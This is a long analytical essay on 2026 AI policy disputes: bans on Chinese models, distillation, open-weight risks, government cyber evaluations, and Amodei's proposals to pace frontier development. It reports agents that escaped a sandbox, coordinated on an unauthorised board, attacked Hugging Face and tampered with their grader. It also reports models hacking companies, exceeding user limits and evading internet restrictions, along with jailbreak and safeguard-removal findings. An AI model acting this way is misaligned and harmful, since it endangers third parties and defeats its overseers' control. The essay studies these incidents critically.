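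OpenAI's actual request was one item in a list of security rules for data centres in "Tier I" countries, meaning American allies and others it considered low-risk. It wrote that the rules "could include" a ban on "PRC-produced equipment (e.g., Huawei Ascend chips) and models that violate user privacy" and that create security risks, such as theft of intellectual property. It is unclear whether the ban would cover every model from the People's Republic of China or only those that violate privacy. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, noted that it was also unclear whether OpenAI meant DeepSeek's online service, its downloadable models or both. Since most businesses run AI in data centres, even the narrow reading could have shut Chinese models out of much of the market.

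The privacy risk depends on who runs the model. Someone who uses DeepSeek's online service sends data to a company that must obey Chinese law, but a bank that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers sends nothing to China. Semafor reports that Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, also says the risk depends on who "owns and operates" the server. Manipulation is a better argument for a rule based on a model's country of origin, because any sabotage the developer trained into the model would remain when the bank ran it. OpenAI presented this as a possibility and did not claim that DeepSeek had done it.

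The Internet Governance Project (2025), an academic research group, called the request protectionist. The rest of OpenAI's submission partly supports that view, because it also cited Chinese competition as a reason to grant relief from state AI laws and the right to train on copyrighted works. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observes that OpenAI and Meta each used DeepSeek's rise to justify policies they had wanted before the company was well known.

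### Complaints about distillation

American developers also complain that Chinese rivals train on the outputs of American models. This practice, called distillation, lets a developer imitate a stronger model with much less computing power than building one from scratch would take. OpenAI told Congress in 2026 that Chinese developers were distilling its models, according to Aigazine. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models, The Decoder reported. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it had found industrial-scale distillation attempts and had changed its service to make them harder. Most of the public evidence for these claims comes from the American companies or from American officials.

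Distillation costs the original developer sales, but it doesn't make the copy more dangerous than an equally capable model trained another way. Dario Amodei's security argument, in a post for Anthropic, is that China can't make enough advanced chips to match American developers, but that distillation lets its companies partly escape this limit and come within a few months of them. The argument is sound if the copying is as extensive as he says and if a narrower American lead is itself a danger.

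OpenAI's position on training data is harder to defend. It objected when competitors trained on its models' answers, though it wanted to train its own models on authors' work without their permission. It can reply that its customers accept terms that forbid this, but authors whose books it used never had the chance to impose such terms.

### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close in capability to the best American models, and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. American officials were soon considering ways to discourage the use of Chinese models, including cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had already looked at adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from using the laboratories' technology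 without a licence.

On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that an OpenAI executive had spoken of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. David Sacks and other critics again saw a risk of regulatory capture.

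Neither company publicly asked for a ban. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework, which the company had not spelled out. Two days later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it. The letter did not mention China, as Shepard (2026) noted, so OpenAI could sign it without strictly contradicting its 2025 submission. But policymakers could hardly tell from the two documents what OpenAI wanted them to do about Kimi K3.

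Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called such models a public good as long as they lack dangerous abilities. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. This concession is more credible because it runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, but he made it after several days of public pressure.

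### The lag and the price

Open-weight models threaten closed developers because they offer nearly the same ability a few months later. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in ability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A closed developer therefore has about four months to charge for a new ability before customers can download a model with a similar one.

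CAISI (2026) gave a longer estimate in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, putting the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own tests suggested about two. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows open models, objects that CAISI's choice of tests greatly affected its result. Some of those tests were private, which makes them harder for outsiders to check but also harder for developers to train for.

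DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro. Anthropic charged $125 for Mythos Preview, about 36 times as much, but Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. CAISI made a fairer comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability to V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, costing between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini. The large savings therefore go to customers who have been paying for more ability than they need.

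There seem to be many such customers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate work does not require the smartest model. In July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. OpenRouter's users are probably more willing to switch models than most businesses. One investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries and leave the rest to OpenAI and Anthropic. That is only a guess, but if it is right, the two companies could lose a lot of money.

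### What publishing the weights changes

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of every downloaded copy. The open letter concedes this, although most of its signatories have an interest in playing it down.

Anyone who has the weights can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and people share such altered versions openly. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, explained in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that removing refusals makes a model answer questions it would otherwise have refused, but doesn't make it more capable. CAISI (2026) warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist hostile prompts. This is equally true of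 American open-weight models, including OpenAI's own.

The signatories answer that defenders need capable models too, that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company, and that closed models also fail. OpenAI's closed models had broken into Hugging Face that month, an example of the last point. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When volunteers repair a program, everyone who installs the new version is safer, but a criminal with an old copy of a model has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

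Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. Neither he nor the signatories offered measurements, and the balance may differ between biology and software.

### What government testers found

NIST published the strongest official criticism of Chinese models in September 2025. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When evaluators used a common technique for defeating safeguards, the same model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for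 the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the results showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement gave American developers an official endorsement that went well beyond what CAISI had measured. CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, so its results can't show that foreign models in general are unsafe.

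Later evaluations found differences among Chinese developers. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but it appeared to resist hijacking and malicious prompts better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. If a Chinese developer can make its models less vulnerable to such attacks, a rule based on nationality is a crude way to address the risk. The attacks also mostly endanger the businesses that build on the model, which could protect themselves if they saw the test results.

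A model that can carry out cyberattacks endangers people who never chose to use it. The British and American institutes reported their joint tests of Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. In 41 tests of writing exploits, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the leading models did so in 20 tests on average.

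Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the frontier, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, and ordinary customers can't do that.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models trailed closed models in cyber abilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing. By either estimate, defenders have only about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with the abilities that closed developers now restrict.

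These results support precautions for any open-weight model that is good enough at hacking, whichever country it comes from. They give much less support to restricting models just because they are Chinese.

### Sincere fears and commercial interests

Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable, because they spend huge sums without having "huge moats" to keep competitors out. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, likewise believes the companies have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". She found it suspicious that people in the industry called for slower frontier development just as Chinese models were undercutting American prices.

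Neither of them claims to have inside evidence, but their account fits the public record better than an explanation based purely on strategy or purely on sincerity. The timing of the warnings can't settle the question of motive, because a better free model increases both the danger and the competition at the same time. OpenAI also didn't choose the date of its 2025 submission, which responded to a government request.

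Companies that want these models to stay available have interests too. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that open-weight models bring Nvidia more customers for its chips while OpenAI and Anthropic want to depend less on Nvidia. Replit, which builds services on other companies' models, gets cheaper models to build on. Forlini suspects that OpenAI opposed a ban because it feared that the government would start deciding which models any company could offer.

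### Remedies that leave the competitor in place

The warnings combine several dangers that call for different rules:

| Danger | What it depends on | A rule that fits | Effect on Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government obtains users' data | Who runs the server | Limits on services hosted by Chinese companies | Others can still run their models |
| A model contains deliberate sabotage | Who trained it | Keep it out of government and critical systems | They lose those customers |
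| Criminals use a model for attacks | Its abilities and published weights | The same tests for every highly capable model | They lose only the models that fail |
| China's military gains an advantage | Access to chips and to American models' outputs | Chip controls and action against distillation | They advance more slowly |

Amodei supports the last two rules. All of his proposals would also help Anthropic, by slowing its Chinese rivals, protecting its models from copying or requiring tests that it can easily afford. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called his position defensible in principle but noted that it suits a well-funded developer. But the tests would apply to Anthropic's own models and exempt weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months.

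Whether such tests were fair would depend on what they required. If a model's safeguards had to survive any alteration, no highly capable open-weight model could pass today, so the test would in effect ban such models. Testers could instead measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed, and let developers publish the weights of any model below a set level of danger. That rule would still stop developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models, but because of a danger that testers had measured.

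Someone would have to write the standard. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a testing body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Von Thun warns against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". The FCC avoided a similar problem when it replaced AT&T's control over competitors' equipment with a federal standard.

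Even a fair American test would not keep a dangerous Chinese model from criminals, because Moonshot can publish weights in China and anyone can copy them. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese government would have to agree. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons might be possible because China would benefit too.

Zhou reports that by mid-October the American government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List. In November it tightened chip controls instead. The new rule, described in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), requires foreign data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries to identify who is using their chips. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries,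 including Malaysia and Singapore. The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, at some cost to Nvidia and the data centres. It does not stop American businesses or criminals from using the models that Chinese companies have already published.

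## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei argued that American developers, including Anthropic, should slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company trains the Grok models, agreed within a day. Critics said competitors who agreed on how fast to improve their products were forming a cartel. Some of the people most afraid of AI thought Amodei was asking for too little. He published a more detailed plan on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest stock-market listing on record.

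### The three steps of September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company without being told to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

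He did not want developers to stop training models. In 2023, he wrote, a pause would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives an outside team continuing access, much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other developers.
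- Coordination among democracies. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
- Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them. These could range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

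According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman said OpenAI had been discussing for weeks the need to "pace the frontier". He promised to admit embedded evaluators too.

Il Foglio's economic analysis *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) separates the first step, which bound Anthropic, from the other two, which would also bind its competitors. It calls the first credible because outside evaluators cost money and limit a company's secrecy and freedom. But Altman made the same promise within a day, which suggests that a company gives up little until it has to keep it.

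### The July attack and similar incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 agents could exploit software flaws. About 95 percent of them ran an unreleased research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Each agent was supposed to work alone inside a sandbox, but they got out and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack that used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw against Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the program grading them.

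METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, investigated the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grading program worked, not to steal the answers.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards for the test and that a configuration error let the agents out. The attack is therefore evidence of careless containment as well as of dangerous models. But nobody had told the agents to cooperate, attack Hugging Face or deceive the grader, and a better sandbox would have contained them without removing their tendency to do these things.

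KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar failures at other developers. In July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations. In August, Meta reported an attack by its Muse model. Google admitted in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. A company gains little by showing that it can't contain its own product, and Google's silence suggests that it saw no advertising value in the story. These incidents make it hard to argue that the companies invented the danger.

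The evidence doesn't establish Amodei's timetable. Il Foglio objects that he never explained how he got from the July attack to an internet-wide one within a year. The newspaper suggests narrower remedies, such as certified containment for tests, fewer permissions for agents, quick incident reporting and full liability for negligence. These would have done more to prevent the July attack than a limit on the pace of development.

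The acceleration of AI development is a better argument for slowing down. In November, METR published a review based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, the models would change about twice as much during a three-month safety study as they would have a year earlier.

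### The five principles of November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a federal law based on five principles. The details below come from *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile conservative commentary published by Hot Air. Its summary largely agrees with the one in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, from the progressive outlet Common Dreams.

| Principle | What the law would do |
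|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require it before a company trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, as well as before release |
| Testing and audits | Have government agencies, or organisations they license, test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and let the government block training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Place them in every frontier company, either from the government or from licensed private organisations |
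| Waiting period | Bar a significantly more capable model from helping to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Pacing | Let an agency set thresholds of capability and block models that pass them without matching safety and security |

In June, before the July attack, Anthropic had asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. The waiting period and the general power over pace went further than both that request and the draft bill that leaked in October, which would have overridden state laws and let a judge stop a model only for an imminent danger. Amodei now wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits, in passages quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's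 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The next bill that Anthropic's lobbyists circulate will show whether the company means to pursue these proposals in Congress.

### How a waiting period would work

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop its next model with the help of its old one, and its newest model would make that work 1.5 times as fast. If it could use the newest model at once, it would finish in 120 days. If it had to wait 60 days, it would do a third of the work with the old model during the wait and the rest in 80 days with the newest model, for a total of 140 days. The 60-day wait would therefore delay the next model by only 20 days.

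The delay grows as AI becomes more useful for research:

| Effect of the new model on research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why the rule fits the danger Amodei described. It delays development only slightly while AI gives researchers modest help, and more once AI does most of the work. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own models, with an exception for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On these assumptions, that voluntary rule delays its next model by five to nine days. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it several times as long.

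Hot Air quotes critics who think Anthropic wants the law to hold its competitors back while it catches up. A waiting period would mostly burden whichever company had the most capable new model, and in November it was unclear which company that was. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of ability and trailed it by three points on another. Anthropic could not have known which company the rule would delay most. Small developers would gain time to catch up if the rule covered only models that advance the frontier.

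Someone would still have to check that companies obeyed. The New Indian Express notes that Amodei's model for an agreement with China is the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Evaluators embedded in American companies could tell the difference, but they are unlikely to gain access to Chinese ones. Hot Air argues that the law would therefore slow only American developers. Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China by other means, such as controls on chips.

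In late November OpenAI published the perplexity of its models after their initial training and asked other developers to do the same, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The measure would be a useful sign of progress in initial training, but it would miss much of what a model learns afterwards, including how to act as an agent. Companies would also have to use the same text for their scores to be comparable.

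### Coordination or cartel

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, replied to the first essay on 18 September. He told the companies to stop claiming they needed relief from antitrust law and said such relief would let them "form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit output, and Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow AI development the same way. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. An example shows the reason for the prohibition. Suppose three developers divide a market equally, and each spends $10 billion a year on new models. If only one cuts its spending to $6 billion, it saves $4 billion but loses customers to the other two. If all three agree to the same cut, each saves $4 billion and keeps its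 third of the market, while customers wait longer for better models.

Such an agreement would benefit the companies whether or not AI was dangerous. Amodei came close to saying so when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant this as reassurance, but a cartel also protects its members from losing commercial advantage to one another.

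Amodei wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable" talks among the companies. According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Amodei asked for a waiver that would let them discuss joint limits on the pace of development. A bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, also addresses antitrust relief. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. In late September, OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had already spoken to Anthropic and Google about pausing development.

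The request for legal cover predated the autumn's events. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier call by Anthropic for regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Asking for that guidance is poor evidence of motive. Good intentions don't make an agreement among competitors legal, so a sincere company would need the guidance as much as a cynical one.

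The remedy matters more, because if a law sets the limits, the companies don't have to agree with each other and need no waiver. Amodei wrote in September that regulating every American frontier developer would be the most effective method, and in November he proposed putting a public agency in charge of the thresholds. This answers much of Sacks's objection. Customers would still wait longer for better models, but officials would have decided that the delay was worthwhile, and Congress could overrule them. The companies could try to influence the thresholds, as they could with any regulation.

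Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objected that Amodei discussed at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker quotes Le Pogam calling the plan "Skynet with a press office". The Commerce Department's sudden order against Anthropic in June makes control over officials a practical concern. Amodei's plan would require the government to follow a defined administrative process before blocking a model, but the fairness of that process would depend on rules he has not yet written.

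### Who evaluates the companies

Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Sacks answered that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that METR has received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister.

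Open Philanthropy disclosed the family tie in 2017, when the couple were engaged and the foundation gave money to OpenAI, where Dario Amodei then worked. The foundation was already funding work on AI risk then, four years before Anthropic was founded, so it did not take up the cause to help the company. How much influence the tie gives Anthropic over METR depends partly on what share of METR's budget came from the foundation.

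Townhall claims more broadly that Anthropic's owners finance the movement that wants Anthropic regulated. It says that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the leader and Moskovitz as one of several participants. Townhall's argument still holds despite the error, because Tallinn also funds AI safety groups. Both men could profit if regulation favoured Anthropic, and their money provides the company with sympathetic experts. But they would probably have given to such groups without owning shares, since they were worried about AI before Anthropic existed.

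METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. That access may be the more serious conflict of interest, because an evaluator that publishes unwelcome findings could lose it. METR's November review is a partial test of its independence. The review found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, which was at odds with the company's calls for restraint but also supported Amodei's claim that AI was accelerating.

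A paid evaluator has a more obvious reason to please the company. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The $200 million a year is about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so the firm could survive losing the contract, but the loss might hurt the managers who run it more. Requiring evaluators to hold a government licence would reduce this problem if officials could revoke it, and having officials choose each company's evaluator would reduce it further.

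The evaluators also seem to have received less access than Amodei promised. Zvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting them in but writes that the companies have not given them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. He calls OpenAI's arrangement "somewhat embedded". Protecting secrets is a legitimate reason to limit access, but it is also a convenient one, since outsiders can't tell what a company has withheld.

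### The agency that the companies passed over

The evaluators' independence was especially important in September because the companies planned to choose them. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, told the Associated Press that the companies intended to set their own terms for audits and pick who would grade them, rather than ask for more oversight from the agency equipped to provide it (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*). Stosz now works at Transluce, which evaluates models, so he has an interest in how the work is divided, but his criticism favours giving more of it to the government.

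The criticism fairly described the first step of Amodei's September plan but was less fair to his record, because Anthropic had proposed in June that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw dangerous models. In November Amodei went further and, according to Hot Air, named CAISI as an agency that could set the thresholds and block models that failed to meet them.

CAISI is not ready for that job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI's technical staff as strong, but no one is legally required to listen to them. Its British counterpart, AISI, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. A suspicious reader could see why a developer might like such a weak regulator, since CAISI would have to rely on the companies for information and perhaps staff.

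But Anthropic has had little success in controlling CAISI. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the agency, partly because the administration was hostile to the company. By naming CAISI, Amodei was offering power over Anthropic's models to an administration that had already shut two of them down. This is better evidence of his sincerity than his choice of METR, though it would be stronger if the administration had shown any interest in accepting the offer.

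### Stock-market listings and elections

The first essay appeared about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing, which raised $81 billion, and less than two months before the midterm elections. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the companies' calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before their listings and to prepare for a change in politics. He thought they were building a "moat" by presenting themselves as the safest investments, with safety as the justification.

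Anthropic had something to gain from looking careful. Townhall cites a CNBC report that the company would tell investors that a public backlash against AI was a risk to its business. The leading company also has the most to gain from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere but points out that his company was ahead in the race he wanted to slow.

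An Anthropic spokesperson replied, correctly, that the company had been asking for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to its training pauses and said that people want to know companies are developing AI safely. Neither reply explains why the call to slow down came in September. The July attack, the faster pace of development and the listing would each explain the timing. Because so many incidents, launches and financial events fell within the same few months, the date doesn't show which of them prompted the call.

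The political incentives were also mixed. Voters generally favour safety rules, but President Trump dismissed the fears as a "hoax", and Anthropic still needed his administration's goodwill. The essay therefore annoyed the sitting president while appealing to the Congress that critics expected voters to elect.

Amodei's second essay is a little more informative because Anthropic had already sold its shares and the elections were over. If he had only wanted a successful listing, he would not have needed to write it. But a listed company still benefits from a higher share price, and insiders usually have to wait several months before they can sell. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, a gain of more than $200 billion based on Hot Air's figure of about $1.5 trillion for the company's valuation at the listing. Nobody has shown that the essay caused the rise, but it does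 suggest that investors did not consider a delay in training a serious loss.

### What the pauses cost

Both companies also slowed some of their own work, which is potentially better evidence than anything they said.

| What the company did | Likely cost | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks in August | Two weeks of progress on models meant for release | It had to repair its controls after the July attack |
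| OpenAI paused other work on its most capable models in September | Unclear, because it set no end date | An agent had got around its internet restrictions |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September | Up to about seven weeks of sales | A model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January | At least six weeks | The training may not have been ready |
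| Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work | Their work on other projects | Customers also want secure products |

OpenAI's pauses were real interruptions in a close race, but the company had strong business reasons for them. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and official inquiries. Researchers inside the company had also raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users set, so few businesses would have paid for it. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, so by shelving the earlier version it lost weeks of sales rather than a whole product. The episodes show that OpenAI would stop when something had gone badly wrong, but they are little evidence of whether it would stop for a danger that had not yet caused trouble.

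Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week delay in model training, and that the company wanted time to secure the model and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that training will not begin until at least January, and Amodei said that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.

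One of the critics quoted by Hot Air thought Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the failure as restraint. The embedded evaluators could settle this if Anthropic let them publish whether the data, code and computers had been ready in November. Even if everything had been ready, the company would not necessarily have lost the full value of six weeks. It could have used the idle computers to serve customers or run other experiments, and starting a model late does not always delay its sale by as long.

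Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic transferred more than 100 employees. At an illustrative $400,000 each, 100 employees cost $40 million a year, about 0.05 percent of what Anthropic raised in its listing. Their lost work is a better measure of what Anthropic gave up, and it was probably worth much more, especially if they were skilled researchers.

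Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic has paused public releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. A long pause would cost Anthropic more than the training delay because it would keep finished products off the market. But Anthropic released Fable 5.2 shortly before its listing, so it may not have had another model ready to sell.

Anthropic's conduct is moderate evidence against a purely cynical strategy. Amodei accepted a delay that rivals did not have to match, and no incident had forced him to, though the publicity may have made up for some of the loss. His decision is much weaker evidence against the possibility that self-interest has shaped what he believes. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be done or how he would find out if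 he were wrong. Even a sincere chief executive is badly placed to notice evidence that AI can't be built safely when his company depends on the opposite being true.

### The complaint that the proposals are too weak

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over fears about where its work was leading, makes almost the opposite complaint from Sacks. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up, instead of turning it into something useful. On this view, the companies gain by asking for moderate rules because the alternative might be a ban.

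Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. *How to pace the US frontier*, from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposes controlling when anyone in a country may develop AI above a given level of ability. Amodei's plan would instead let a company keep advancing if it meets the safety requirements. These last two plans would differ most if developers learned to pass the safety tests faster than they learned to control their models.

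Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that already exist, including the use of AI in weapons. Many of the policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried about this kind of agenda-setting. Amodei's tests would cover cyberattacks, a present danger, but not military use or surveillance.

Kokotajlo's claim is hard to test because nobody knows what Congress would have done if the companies had kept quiet. The pressure had not obviously faded by the end of November. Senators were still calling for action, and AI had been a noticeable issue in the elections. But the main official response so far fits his complaint fairly well.

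### The White House accord and the position in December

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In November Amodei cited the accord as support for steps like the embedded evaluators he proposed.

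The companies gained official validation from the accord and gave up little in return. They could tell investors and customers that the president had endorsed their approach to safety, and he could say that he had acted without regulating them. But the accord did not protect them from competitors or slow anyone down. If it benefited the industry and harmed the public, it did so by delaying binding rules.

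The Federal Trade Commission was less accommodating. On 30 September an official there confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so Amodei's essay can't have prompted it. The investigation could produce evidence that outsiders lack, such as internal messages about safety claims, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

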